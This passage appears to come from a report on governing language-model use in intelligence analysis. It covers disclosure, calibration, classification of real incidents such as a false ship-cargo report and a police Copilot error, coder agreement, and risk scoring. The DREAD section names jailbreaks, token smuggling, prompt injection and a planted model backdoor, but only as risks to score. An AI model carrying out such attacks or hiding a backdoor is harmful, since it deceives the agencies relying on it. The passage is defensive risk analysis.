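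This suggests that an agency delegating work to a model can rely on spot checks if an analyst can repeat the work, but should otherwise require a track record on similar material before anyone bases a judgement on the output. Thinking of analysis as delegation does not settle how good that record has to be, or whether the policymaker, who agreed to rely on the analyst, should be told about the model.

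### Telling decision-makers that AI was involved

The study by Hughes and colleagues deals with that last question. Britain's Joint Intelligence Organisation and Britain's signals intelligence agency, GCHQ, commissioned it from CETaS, which carried it out between June 2023 and January 2024. Thirty analysts, assessment staff and other officials took part in interviews and focus groups. In a tabletop exercise about election security, another 16 senior officials had to respond to assessments based on the invented output of an AI classification system.

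The officials examined the AI-based material much more closely than is usual for other sources. All of them were uncomfortable with outputs that nobody could interpret, and they wanted corroborating evidence. They were more willing to believe that AI could identify an event than that it could establish the cause. They would have used its output to start an investigation, but not as the only basis for a high-stakes decision. People with technical knowledge dominated the discussion, and one participant who knew little about AI felt unable to decide.

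This is close to the opposite of automation bias, in which analysts accept a model's output too easily. Here their readers may reject it too easily, and either error can cause a warning to fail. The evidence is thin. The sixteen participants knew that researchers were watching them, and no comparison group saw the same assessment without the AI. The fictional system was also a classifier, so officials might react differently to a language model, especially now that many more of them use one.

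Hughes and colleagues argue that readers should be told about a model's use if an error by the model would invalidate the judgement. They do not want every use labelled, because mentioning a model that only helped to corroborate a source could distract the reader. Most of the people they consulted thought a finished report usually needed no more than a statement that AI had been used, since the analyst remains responsible for evaluating the tool.

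They propose simplifying the technical details in steps. The analyst first reduces several measures, such as error rates and the origin of the training data, to the model's accuracy and its consistency over time. The analyst then combines those two into a single "statistical confidence" rating, which would influence both the probability term in the report and the statement of analytical confidence. The rating makes more sense as an influence on the statement of confidence than on the probability term. If a poorly tested model supplies the evidence that a brigade will move, the analyst has a reason to be less confident in the estimate, but not to think the move less likely.

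The study makes six recommendations:

- The Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment, who sets British analytic standards, should write guidance on expressing AI-related uncertainty and on when to disclose the use of AI.
- Reports should stay readable for non-specialists, with technical detail available on request.
- The government's Intelligence Assessment Academy should work out what training analysts need.
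- Decision-makers and their staff should be offered basic training in AI.
- Experts should offer short briefings before high-stakes decisions that rest on AI.
- A formal programme should accredit AI systems used in analysis.

In the UK government's *AI will be key to future national security decision making*, published with the study on 23 April 2024, Deputy Prime Minister Oliver Dowden promised only to "carefully consider" the findings. That government left office the same year, and its promise does not show that any of the six recommendations took effect. The American notice requirement in Directive 505 is the clearest rule of the kind the study recommended, although how much influence counts as "substantial" is debatable.

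Even under a disclosure rule, analysts have an incentive to hide their use of a model. *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2025) describes experiments with German theses in which evaluators preferred identical texts when they were labelled as written by a human, even if the label was false. Without labels, experts and non-experts struggled to tell which texts a model had written. Readers may therefore judge an analyst who discloses more harshly than one who does not, and they will probably not detect the undisclosed use. An agency would do better to have its software record model use automatically than to depend on analysts to report it.

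Undisclosed use also makes homogenisation harder to spot, because a supervisor who does not know that analysts asked the same model will not know to discount their agreement. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) discusses this danger among forecasters who privately consult the same AI source.

### Comparing analysts with and without the tool

Analysts also make mistakes without a model, so a list of errors made with one does not show that the model did harm. For example, Britain's Butler Review of 2004 found that several key judgements about Iraqi weapons did not properly reflect the limits of the underlying intelligence, as Hughes and colleagues recount. They also argue that refusing to use AI carries its own risk, because analysts may miss patterns in material they have no time to read. A fair assessment compares an analyst using the model with the same analyst, or a similar one, working without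 it.

The closest evidence comes from forecasting, where predictions can eventually be checked against events. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) cites a preregistered study in which an AI assistant made people's forecasts more accurate. This was true even when the researchers had instructed the assistant to be overconfident, though the study does not establish why.

*Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (2025) drew the conclusion in its title from an experiment with 1,364 people. In the first round, before any intervention, participants' confidence (62%) was close to their accuracy (61%).

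The two findings are compatible, because people can be right more often and still overstate their confidence. Forecasters measure both together with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event occurred, 0 if it did not). Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. Suppose an analyst working alone is right 60% of the time and always states 65% confidence. With the tool, the same analyst is right 70% of the time but always states 90% confidence.

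Alone: 0.60 × (1 − 0.65)² + 0.40 × 0.65² ≈ 0.243

With the tool: 0.70 × (1 − 0.90)² + 0.30 × 0.90² = 0.250

The analyst is right more often with the tool but has a slightly worse Brier score, no better than that of someone who answers 50% every time. Stating 70% would have improved the score to 0.21. An agency that counted only correct answers would consider the tool a success, while one that looked only at Brier scores might abandon it when the analyst only needed to use less confident wording.

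Results may also depend on who is using the tool. *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting* (2026) studied 78 students and other adults in teams of three. Twelve teams worked without AI, while 14 had access to one of four language models. Team members' abilities predicted the aided teams' results, but the models' benchmark scores did not. However, only three or four teams used each model on average, too few to show that the choice of model is unimportant.

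A third comparison, with the tool working alone, matters more as AI forecasting improves. According to *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, AI systems improved in forecasting tournaments in 2024 and 2025 but still did worse than elite human forecasters. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) then reported a system whose results on a standard benchmark were statistically indistinguishable from those of superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (2026) cites work by the Forecasting Research Institute in which AI forecast geopolitical events better than humans did.

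An agency can make all three comparisons using old cases whose outcomes it knows, as long as the model could not have learned those outcomes in training. In this hypothetical test, analysts judge each of 100 cases, see the model's answer and then give a final judgement.

| First judgement | Model's answer | Cases | Final judgement correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 45 | 45 |
| Right | Wrong | 15 | 9 |
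| Wrong | Right | 30 | 18 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 10 | 0 |

The analysts were right in 60 cases when working alone and in 72 with the model. Wrong advice led them to abandon six correct judgements, which is automation bias, but good advice led them to correct 18 wrong ones. The model alone would have been right in 75 cases, three more than the analysts using it, because they rejected good advice 12 times and overruled bad advice only nine times. Training them to distrust the model more might make their results worse.

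The test has limits for intelligence work because public forecasting questions are clearly worded and have definite answers, whereas an analyst may have to explain an adversary's motives from three reports, one of them planted. Hughes and colleagues also warn that corroborating AI outputs by hand could use up the time the tool saves, so the test should compare an analyst who gets two hours with the model to one who gets two hours without it.

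Writing down a first judgement is also a remedy for over-reliance, so the test probably makes analysts look more careful than they usually are. To find out how they normally behave, the agency would need another group that sees the model's answer from the start.

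## Classifying a real incident step by step

The missile brigade is an invented example, so nothing about it is uncertain unless the example needs it to be. Real incidents come with missing facts, and the first public accounts often mix what happened with somebody's diagnosis. An investigator can keep the two apart in four steps:

1. Fix the facts. Write down each reported fact with its origin and date. If ten articles repeat one news story, count one source. Leave out explanations such as "the AI hallucinated".
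2. Split the event into links. Six links cover most cases: input, model output, drafting, review, dissemination and decision. A model may appear at more than one of them.
3. Label the failure visible at each link. "No failure known" is a valid label. Suspected causes go in a separate field.
4. Record what is unknown, and which document or witness could settle it. Date the record, because later evidence may change the labels.

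### The false report about a Chinese ship

In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, US military officials received an intelligence report that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. The military prepared to intercept the ship, then called off the operation when officials found that the report was wrong. CNN revealed the episode on 18 September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026).

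Other outlets retold CNN's story, which relied on four anonymous sources, with small differences. Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026) reports that all four said armed personnel were preparing to board, while Schuler's *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (2026) attributes this detail to only two. The record should use the lower number until someone checks it against CNN's text. Accounts also differ on whether the analyst worked for Special Operations Command or for its Pacific branch in Hawaii. All these articles draw on CNN's, so together they count as one source.

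| Link | What CNN's sources reported | Label | What is unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | The analyst gave a chatbot intelligence about the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined open sources with classified signals intelligence | No failure known | Whether any of this material was false, outdated or planted |
| Model output | The chatbot misidentified the cargo | False statement, type unknown | The true cargo, and the documents the chatbot used |
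| Drafting | The analyst used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report | Possible automation bias | Whether the analyst opened the sources, and whether the second step removed any caveats |
| Review | Officials examined the report closely only shortly before the operation | Late review, possibly a skipped one | Whether anyone reviewed the report before it went out |
| Dissemination | The report circulated within the military | Possible undisclosed use | Whether the report carried a notice about AI |
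| Decision | Armed personnel prepared to board and aircraft took off, then officials stopped the operation | Near miss | What prompted the closer look |

The model output is the hardest link to label. CNN could not determine what the ship was carrying, and nobody has published the chatbot's answer. Suppose the manifest listed vacuum pumps, which both food factories and uranium enrichment plants use. At least three different failures could then have produced the same false report:

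- The chatbot wrote "centrifuge parts" although no document mentioned any. That would be an invented fact.
- The chatbot correctly reported the pumps but concluded that they were for a weapons programme. That would be an unsupported inference.
- An intercepted message wrongly called the pumps centrifuge parts, and the chatbot repeated it. The model would have summarised a false source accurately.

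A citation checker would probably catch a fact the chatbot invented but not one it repeated from a false source, so an agency that bought the checker because of this incident would be guessing at the cause. The chatbot's log and the documents it retrieved would show which happened, so the incident record should list them as missing evidence.

Press accounts of the incident disagree about what went wrong. Raw Story's *US military chaos as AI chatbot 'almost started a war'* (2026) describes the chatbot as "inventing" a threat in the headline but making a "bad guess" in the text, which are different failures. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) attributes the mistaken identification to the analyst, while Schuler attributes it to the chatbot. A reader relying on a single article could therefore classify the incident as an invention by the chatbot,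 a bad guess by the chatbot, or an error by the analyst.

The drafting step should have its own entry because this second use of AI did a different kind of damage. According to Schuler, the familiar format apparently made the flawed analysis look like a conventional intelligence product. Nothing in the published accounts suggests that the drafting step added a false fact. But if the first answer contained a caveat such as "possibly", the drafting step could have removed it. Comparing the two outputs would show whether it did.

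The evidence supports only "possible" automation bias. *Quiet Cognitive Coup of GenAI* (2026), an article on the CIA's website, warns that analysts under time pressure, which is common in war, may accept AI-generated content uncritically. But the analyst may have misread the manifest while checking the answer against it, or may have expected to find weapons parts and asked a leading question. Seeing the prompt would help distinguish these explanations.

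On the dissemination link, Ynet writes that officials "discovered" the use of AI when they looked more closely. This suggests that the report carried no notice of AI use, though a busy reader could have missed one. ODNI's Directive 505 requires such notices from intelligence agencies. Special Operations Command is a military command, not one of the 18 intelligence agencies, so an investigator would first have to establish which rule applied. Schuler adds that CNN found no single standard across the military and the intelligence community for verifying AI-generated information.

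Freedberg (2025) reported that the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite images and maps, already uses a standard notice, "machine-generated GEOINT", on products that no person has touched. That wording would not have suited the ship report, because an analyst asked the question, ordered the formatting and sent out the result. A notice for work done by both a person and a model has to identify which parts came from the model.

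The incident may also have involved a leak. Ynet reports that it was unclear whether the analyst used a commercial chatbot or a government system. The chatbot had access to classified signals intelligence, which suggests a government system but does not prove it. If the analyst pasted secret material into an unapproved commercial service, that would be recorded as a separate failure, even if the chatbot had identified the cargo correctly.

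### What the senators' letter adds

Three Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, responded in a letter to the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, and the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton. Targeted News Service dates the letter 19 September, one day after CNN's article. According to IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026), the senators asked that inspectors general, the internal watchdogs of government departments, have unrestricted access to investigate.

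The letter contains little new evidence about the ship. It cites "a public report", and IANS notes that the material the senators released does not independently establish the failures. An investigator who listed CNN's article and the letter as two sources would be counting the same anonymous sources twice. Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, may know more than the letter discloses, but an investigator can record only what it discloses.

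The senators' wording is more careful than most of the headlines. They refer to "potential AI-hallucination" in the ship case and elsewhere distinguish outputs based on outdated data from "outright hallucination". They also write that strong standards should ensure that no disseminated product contains AI-generated errors, which locates the failure in review and dissemination as well as in the chatbot. Even a better chatbot would make some errors, so the remedy must also include someone to catch them.

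An inspector general could fill in most of the table's last column by obtaining the log, the manifest and the analyst's account. Until then, classifying the incident as "false statement, type unknown" is more useful than confidently guessing the type.

### The football match that never took place

The second case, which involves a British police force, has much better public evidence. On 6 November 2025 the football club Aston Villa played Maccabi Tel Aviv in Birmingham. Beforehand, West Midlands Police advised the local safety advisory group, which brings together the bodies that plan for public events. On 16 October the group advised that Maccabi's supporters should receive no tickets. On 24 October the force gave the group a written intelligence report, which said that Maccabi's most recent match in Britain had been against West Ham on 9 November 2023, but no such match took place.

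The Home Secretary had asked the police inspectorate to examine the affair. *Inspection of police forces' contributions to safety advisory groups* (Cooke, 2026), a letter from the head of the inspectorate dated 14 January, set out preliminary views based on about 200 documents and 20 interviews. The Chief Constable had told the inspectors, and then a parliamentary committee, that the force did not use AI to prepare the report. Another interviewee told the inspectors that the false match was "an AI hallucination" from a search with Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant.

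On that evidence alone, the entry for the model-output link should have read "non-existent match stated as fact; AI involvement disputed". The Chief Constable, Craig Guildford, later told the committee that Copilot had produced the error, so an investigator could update the part about AI involvement and leave the description of the visible failure unchanged.

Calling the error a "hallucination" is still a claim about its cause. Copilot can search the web as well as generate text, so it might have invented the match or repeated a mistake from a web page. Its search history could show which. This case is much easier to check than the ship case, because anyone can compare the claim with a list of fixtures, whereas CNN could not find out what the ship was carrying.

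The failures at the later links are clearer. Cooke found that some of the report's material had not passed through the force's dedicated intelligence structure, and that the officer in charge of intelligence for the event did not help prepare it. As a result, the force did not properly validate everything it relied on, so the label for this failure is skipped review. The report also contained sensitive material that the force should have redacted, and somebody later leaked it to the media. This is a dissemination failure, but nothing in Cooke's letter connects it to an AI tool.

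The dates help establish whether the error affected the decision. The group gave its advice eight days before it received the written report, and Cooke found that the force's oral briefing on 16 October did not include the report's additional errors. The written claim about West Ham therefore cannot have persuaded the group to exclude the supporters. However, Cooke writes that the inaccuracies would have been in the commanders' minds when they made their recommendation. The group's chair also intended to use the written report for "a wholly fresh consideration" of the issue, so the false claim could still have affected whether the advice stood.

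### One AI error among eight

Cooke lists seven other inaccuracies in the same report. They concern the disorder around Maccabi's match against Ajax in Amsterdam in November 2024, and Cooke attributes none of them to AI.

| Statement in the police report | What the inspectorate found | Visible failure |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 officers were on duty | Dutch police deployed 1,200. They said they had mentioned 5,000 in connection with a match in Paris | Figure attached to the wrong event |
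| Over 200 fans had links to Israel's armed forces | The force had run several sources together | Unsupported statement |
| Fans targeted Muslim communities | Fans targeted individuals, not residential communities | Overstatement |
| Fans tore down Palestinian flags | Dutch police knew of one flag; official reports record three incidents involving flags | Overstatement |
| Fans seriously assaulted Muslim taxi drivers | An official report mentions one assault on one driver | Overstatement |
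| Fans threw members of the public into the river | Someone, apparently from a pro-Palestinian group, threw a Maccabi fan into a canal | Reversal of roles |
| Several officers suffered injuries | One officer lost some hearing | Overstatement |

Several of these errors look like ones a language model would make. A person may have mistakenly moved the figure of 5,000 from Paris to Amsterdam after a video call, but in a summary the same mistake would look like a typical grounding failure. Unless the record shows who or what produced each error, an agency that finds AI was used in one part of a report might blame the AI for every error in it.

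All seven errors made the disorder, or the fans' part in it, look worse. If each error had been equally likely to make things look better or worse, all seven would have pointed the same way about once in 64 cases (2 × 0.5⁷). This calculation is rough, because the errors are not independent and Cooke's list may not be complete, but it supports Cooke's conclusion that confirmation bias influenced the force's assessment. Cooke found no evidence that antisemitism or malign intent influenced any individual officer.

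Removing Copilot would have prevented one of the eight errors, but the one-sided evidence and the skipped review would have remained. A force that responded only by banning Copilot would therefore leave most of the problem in place. The press attention to the AI error is understandable, since a match that never happened is easy to explain.

Some gaps in this record may be permanent. Nobody recorded the force's video meeting with the Dutch police on 1 October, and the officer who attended threw away the handwritten notes after writing them up in an email. Cooke could not establish exactly what the Dutch police had said. A record should distinguish an unknown like this from one that an investigator could still resolve, such as the contents of a chatbot's log.

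### Comparing three sets of labels

The next table applies BENGAL's topics, Israelsen and Sarkar's categories and OWASP's 2026 list to both cases. "None" means the framework has no suitable category for the failure as described in the public evidence.

| Failure | BENGAL topic | Israelsen and Sarkar | OWASP, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ship: the chatbot misidentified the cargo | Hallucinations and inferences, or imperfect or poisoned sources | Reliability, as misinformation or hallucination | Misinformation, or Data and Model Poisoning if someone planted a false source |
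| Ship: the analyst accepted the answer without enough checking, if that is what happened | None | None | Misinformation, as overreliance |
| Ship: the analyst sent secrets to a commercial chatbot, if that is what happened | Safe information flow | Safety and privacy | Sensitive Information Disclosure |
| Police: the report cited a match that never took place | Hallucinations and inferences | Reliability, as hallucination | Misinformation |
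| Police: seven other errors favoured one conclusion | None | None | None |
| Police: material bypassed the intelligence structure | None | None | Misinformation, as overreliance, but only for the false match |
| Police: the report contained unredacted sensitive material | None | None | None |

In BENGAL, the chatbot's error about the cargo belongs under hallucinations and inferences if the documents were sound, and under imperfect or poisoned sources if one of them was false. Whether they were sound is not public. OWASP's "Misinformation" is easier to apply on the first day because it is broad, but it doesn't distinguish the chatbot's error from the analyst's failure to check.

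The categories in Israelsen and Sarkar's scheme also overlap. "Misinformation" fits the ship incident whatever caused it, but choosing "hallucination" would mean guessing the cause. Both labels fit the football match, so two coders could put the same kind of incident in different categories.

All three frameworks classify the false match reasonably well but cover almost nothing else in the police case. That is acceptable for frameworks meant to classify weaknesses in AI, but it becomes a problem when an organisation uses one of them as its only form for recording incidents. Staff then have a place to record the Copilot error but nowhere to record confirmation bias or skipped review, and they may consider the incident explained once they have recorded the error.

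The seven other errors also don't belong under BENGAL's topic on bias, which concerns slant in a model's output. If evidence emerged that a model had drafted those sentences, the bias label would be correct and the investigator should apply it.

### Where a language model category stops

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, two American Tomahawk missiles struck an elementary school and its grounds in the town of Minab. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) reports that more than 150 people died, at least 123 of them children. *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that a UN mission put the death toll at 157 and found grounds to believe the strike was a war crime.

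Discussions of AI failures often mention the Iran school strike alongside the ship, and the senators' letter names both. But there is little public evidence about the role of AI in the strike. The Pentagon opened an investigation in March and had not released the results when The Jerusalem Post published *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. In October, EconoTimes reported that the results were still unpublished and the role of AI unresolved. Most of what is known comes from a Bloomberg investigation, which cited officials involved in the review.

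Erfan's summary of Bloomberg's reporting lists four contributing factors: flawed intelligence, outdated satellite imagery, staffing cuts and overreliance on AI. The headline mentions only AI. According to EconoTimes, Bloomberg also reported that Maven, the military's AI-assisted targeting system, had recommended the site. David Petraeus, a retired general, said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision, but his belief should not be recorded as a finding.

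A useful test at each link is to ask whether the failure could have happened in the same way without a language model.

| Reported factor | Could it happen without a language model? | Where to classify it |
|---|---|---|
| Outdated satellite imagery | Yes, an analyst working by hand could use the same old images | Input: outdated source |
| Staffing cuts | Yes | A condition that made review weaker |
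| Maven's recommendation | Yes, if software other than a language model produced it | Output of an AI system, type to be established |
| Overreliance on AI | Yes, people can trust any machine too much | Automation bias |

On this evidence, nothing about Minab belongs in a category reserved for language models. Maven combines many kinds of data and software, and "AI" in a headline may refer to image recognition or to a program that ranks targets. If the inquiry showed that a language model had summarised the file on the site and left out a crucial fact, the model-output link would move into the language model category, but the outdated images would not.

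That possibility is plausible. The full title of The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* also mentions a missed note that identified one target as a school. A model might have dropped the note from a summary, a search might have failed to find it, or a person might never have opened the file. Only the first would strictly be an omission by a language model. Commands were responsible for verifying their intelligence long before AI, and The Decoder quotes Jack Shanahan, a retired general who ran the Maven project in its early years, as saying that a command has no excuse for failing to do so.

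The human categories apply to more systems than the model categories do. Automation bias applies to Maven as much as to a chatbot, so an agency can use one set of human-error labels for all its machines. But "invented fact" or "sycophancy" may mean little for a program that ranks coordinates. An agency that files every AI-related incident under language models would overcount language-model incidents, and it might buy citation checkers when it needed newer satellite images.

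In March, an early legal analysis, Orenstein's *When Intelligence Fails* (2026), framed the strike as a failure of intelligence under the law of armed conflict, without using the AI label. "Failure of intelligence" is a broader category and will remain accurate whatever the inquiry finds about the software.

### Checking whether two people agree

Even with good facts, two careful people may label the same incident differently. An agency can measure this disagreement before it relies on its own statistics, for example by having two coders independently sort 40 incidents into "model error" and "human error" and comparing their labels.

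| | Second coder: model | Second coder: human | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First coder: model | 18 | 6 | 24 |
| First coder: human | 6 | 10 | 16 |
| Total | 24 | 16 | 40 |

The coders agree on 28 of the 40 incidents, or 70%, but they would agree on 52% by chance. Each coder chose "model" for 60% of the incidents and "human" for 40%. If they assigned labels at random in those proportions, both would choose "model" for 36% of the incidents (0.6 × 0.6) and "human" for 16% (0.4 × 0.4).

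Cohen's kappa, named after the psychologist Jacob Cohen, corrects for this. It divides the agreement above chance by the most that the coders could have achieved above chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

κ = (0.70 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) = 0.18 / 0.48 = 0.375

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The coders' agreement was a little over a third of the way from chance to perfect. This is "fair" on a common scale, but the scale's cut-offs are arbitrary, and how much agreement is enough depends on how the labels will be used. An agency that planned to divide its training budget according to these labels should want a much higher kappa.

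Forty incidents also give only a rough estimate. A standard approximation puts the 95% confidence interval at about 0.08 to 0.67, so the true agreement could be anywhere from barely above chance to fairly good. The agency should treat 0.375 as a reason to examine the definitions.

Raw agreement can mislead when one label is much more common. If both coders said "model" for 36 incidents and disagreed on the other four, with each choosing "model" for two of them, they would agree 90% of the time. But each would have chosen "model" for 95% of the incidents, so chance would produce 90.5% agreement and kappa would be slightly negative. The coders would have shown no ability to agree on which incidents involved human error.

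The 12 disputed incidents are the most useful part of the exercise, because in many of them both coders may be right. In the ship report, a chatbot produced a wrong output and an analyst passed it on. If the form allows only one label for the whole event, the coders have to choose which of these matters more. Reporters also disagreed about whether to blame the chatbot or the analyst.

The agency could solve this by splitting the event, replacing the single choice with two questions: "Was the model's output wrong?" and "Did a person pass on a wrong output without the required check?" For the ship, the answers are "yes" and "not established". Suppose both coders now answer yes to the first question for 26 of the 40 incidents and no for 10. They disagree on the other four, with each coder answering yes to two. They agree on 90% of the incidents, chance agreement is 58%, and kappa rises to about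 0.76.

Coders also need "not established" as an option. If they use it often, the agency has too little evidence to classify its incidents, and rewriting the definitions will not help much. The agency should instead keep prompts, outputs and retrieved documents for longer.

Coders can agree closely and still be wrong. Two coders who both read the headline "Pentagon Blames AI," for example, might make the same mistake about Minab. Coders should work independently and from the original documents where they can, and an agency should occasionally compare their labels with the results of a full investigation.

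### What incident databases can show

Agencies that want cases beyond their own can use public databases of AI incidents. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a monitor that collects news about AI incidents and hazards. Each entry has a short summary and the reasons for its label.

These entries are useful leads but poor evidence. The summary in OECD's *Chinese AI Firms Expose U.S. Military Movements During Iran Conflict* (2026) is tagged "AI generated", and a notice warns against treating the monitor's information as the OECD's official view. An AI summary might record an invented fact if it relied on Raw Story's headline about the ship, or an analyst's mistake if it relied on The Straits Times. An investigator should follow the entry to the original source and use that source to relabel the incident.

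Databases also include very different kinds of entries. In the Chinese case, companies used AI to analyse satellite images and reveal American troop movements. The AI may have worked as its owners wanted, and the harm fell on someone else. OECD's *US Navy's 'Project 33' Integrates AI and Robotics to Counter China* (2024) describes a plan, which the monitor included because of possible future risks. A keyword search for "military" and "intelligence" could easily return both, but neither belongs in a count of analysts' errors.

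A database can show that a kind of failure has happened at least once, which is enough to test whether a classification covers it. But we cannot tell from it how often the failure happens, because it does not record how many times people used a model without trouble. Suppose a database lists 12 false intelligence reports one year and 24 the next. If the use of models tripled in the meantime and reporting habits stayed the same, the failure rate fell by a third. If journalists became more interested in such failures, we cannot tell from these figures how the rate changed.

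Secrecy makes the gap larger in intelligence work. The ship incident took place in spring and became public in September, after people familiar with it spoke to CNN, so a search of any public database in August would have missed it. The West Midlands error became known because the force's report leaked, newspapers questioned it and inspectors could interview the people involved. Most agencies' mistakes get no such scrutiny, and near misses that an analyst corrects probably leave no public trace. The senators asked investigators whether other serious failures in AI-assisted targeting had gone undisclosed, a question no public database could answer.

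Unlike the public databases, an agency's own log can record every report that a model helped to produce, including the correct ones, so the agency can calculate an error rate. If 2,000 reports in a year involved a model and reviewers found false statements in 30 of them, the known rate is 1.5%. The true rate is higher if reviewers missed some, and a second team could estimate how many by rechecking a random sample of the reports that passed.

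## Rating the risks and deciding which uses to allow

To write rules about use, an agency has to rate how likely each kind of failure is and how much harm it would do. The error rate alone is not enough to decide whether to keep using a tool, because a rate of 1.5% might be tolerable in a digest of foreign newspapers but reckless to accept in a warning that could start a military operation.

### How a risk grid works, and how it misleads

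Assessors usually rate risks with a grid, scoring each risk from 1 to 5 for both likelihood and severity, then multiplying the two scores. Managers deal with the highest-scoring risks first. Grids are quick to fill in and easy to explain, and researchers use similar ones for policy. The University of Virginia's *U.S. Intelligence Community Data Policy and AI Risk Matrix* (2026), for instance, accompanies a report that ranks unresolved problems in how American agencies govern their data.

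A grid can give two very different risks the same score:

| Risk | Likelihood | Severity | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model formats a report wrongly | 5 | 2 | 10 |
| A false report starts a military operation | 2 | 5 | 10 |

Suppose a likelihood of 5 means about 250 times a year and a likelihood of 2 means once in ten years. Suppose also that each formatting error wastes $100 of staff time and each operation based on a false report costs $1 billion, leaving aside any deaths. The expected cost is then $25,000 a year for the formatting errors and $100 million a year for the false reports, which is 4,000 times as much, but both risks get the same score on the grid.

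The two risks tie because the scores are only ranks. Severity 5 is worse than severity 2, but nobody has shown that it is two and a half times as bad. If the agency had numbered its five severity levels 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16, the formatting error would still score 10 and the false report would score 32, even though neither risk had changed.

How an agency divides its categories also affects the scores. A single entry for "false report starts an operation" might deserve a likelihood of 3, for a score of 15. If the agency splits it into invented facts, unsupported inferences and planted sources, each might get a likelihood of 2 and score only 10. The more detailed classification would push the agency's worst risk down its list. To avoid this, the agency should add up related entries before ranking them.

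### Scoring attacks with DREAD

DREAD, a method associated with Microsoft, scores attacks on five criteria:

- Damage is how much harm a successful attack would do.
- Reproducibility is how reliably an attacker could repeat it.
- Exploitability is how little skill and effort it takes.
- Affected users is how many people it would reach.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker could find the weakness.

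Assessors often score each DREAD criterion from 1 to 10 and average the scores. *Securing educational LLMs* (Zahid, Sewwandi and colleagues, 2026) applies DREAD to 50 attacks on language models used in education and rates four as critical: token smuggling (disguising forbidden words so that a filter misses them), adversarial prompts, direct prompt injection, and multi-step jailbreaks.

All four attacks reach the model through its prompt, which makes sense for a school, where thousands of students can type whatever they like. In an intelligence agency, vetted staff write most of the prompts, and hostile text is more likely to arrive in the documents the agency collects. An agency could reuse the list of attacks but would have to score them again.

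The scores are also partly guesswork. Zahid and colleagues acknowledge that the field lacks the data to support the scores and that their own judgement may have biased the results. They tried to reduce the problem by consulting experts and drawing on findings from other sectors. They consider the five criteria independent, which is doubtful because an attack that takes little skill is usually easy to repeat.

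Averaging creates a further problem for intelligence work, as two invented scores show:

| Attack | Damage | Reproducibility | Exploitability | Affected users | Discoverability | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An employee tricks a chatbot into giving a rude answer | 2 | 9 | 9 | 2 | 10 | 6.4 |
| A foreign service hides a backdoor in the agency's main model | 10 | 8 | 2 | 9 | 1 | 6.0 |

The prank ranks above the backdoor, mainly because it is easier to carry out and to discover. But a foreign service has the skill to carry out difficult attacks, and a weakness that is hard to discover is also hard for the agency to notice. If discoverability were left out, the averages would be 5.5 for the prank and 7.25 for the backdoor.

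Like the attack catalogues, DREAD assumes an attacker, so most of an analyst's everyday errors would need a different method.

### Rating severity first

An agency can avoid the false tie by rating severity before it considers likelihood. It could require a senior official to approve any use in which a failure could kill someone, expose a source or start an operation, however unlikely that failure seems. The official would then review the risk of the false report without having to weigh it against the formatting error.

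The threshold should cover only harm that an output could cause without another independent check in between. Almost any output could contribute to a disaster through a long enough chain of events. A mistranslated headline might mislead an analyst, whose report might mislead a minister. If the threshold covered every such chain, the official would have to approve everything and would soon stop reading the requests.

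Likelihood is easier to judge as a range than as a single score. Suppose an agency sends out 2,000 reports a year that a model helped write. The agency does not know how often one of them will lead to a mistaken operation, but it can estimate the likelihood of each step between the report and that outcome.

| Step | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Reports with a false main judgement | 0.5% | 2% |
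| False reports that reviewers miss | 10% | 40% |
| Missed reports that would start an operation | 1% | 5% |
| False operations a year | 0.01 | 0.8 |

The estimates range from once a century to nearly once a year. Unlike a likelihood of "2", this range makes the uncertainty clear, and the agency can use it to decide what to measure. If a test with planted errors showed that reviewers miss only 10% of false reports, the high estimate would fall from 0.8 to 0.2 a year, or once in five years. The calculation assumes that reviewers are equally good at catching alarming and routine errors, which may be wrong because officials often have the least time to check the most urgent reports.

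Irreversible harm needs separate treatment. If an adversary learns a source's name, the agency cannot undo the disclosure, whereas it can correct a translation the next day. Averages are a poor guide to such harm because the agency may not get a second chance. The table shows how an agency could turn these ideas into rules.

| Use of a model | Worst likely result of an unchecked error | Can the agency undo it? | Rule |
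|---|---|---|---|
| Formatting a report | The agency has to reissue it | Yes | Ordinary: occasional spot checks |
| Translating newspapers | An analyst misreads an article | Usually | Ordinary: a linguist checks any passage that the analyst quotes |
| Summarising secret reports | A misleading assessment | Until somebody acts on it | Restricted: approved system, with every citation checked |
| Drafting a warning that could start an operation | Deaths | No | Restricted: a second source, and a named officer who has read the originals |
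| Sending secret text to an unapproved chatbot | An exposed source | No | Prohibited |

### What a usable test result looks like

Ratings like these depend on test results, and a score such as "faithfulness: 0.97" is hard to use because it does not show what the tool got wrong, on what material, or how much the score might change if someone repeated the test. In its plan for BENGAL, IARPA asked for metrics that are easy to interpret and replicate, let testers calculate confidence bounds, stay comparable over time, and are "actionable", meaning they inform changes in the technical approach.

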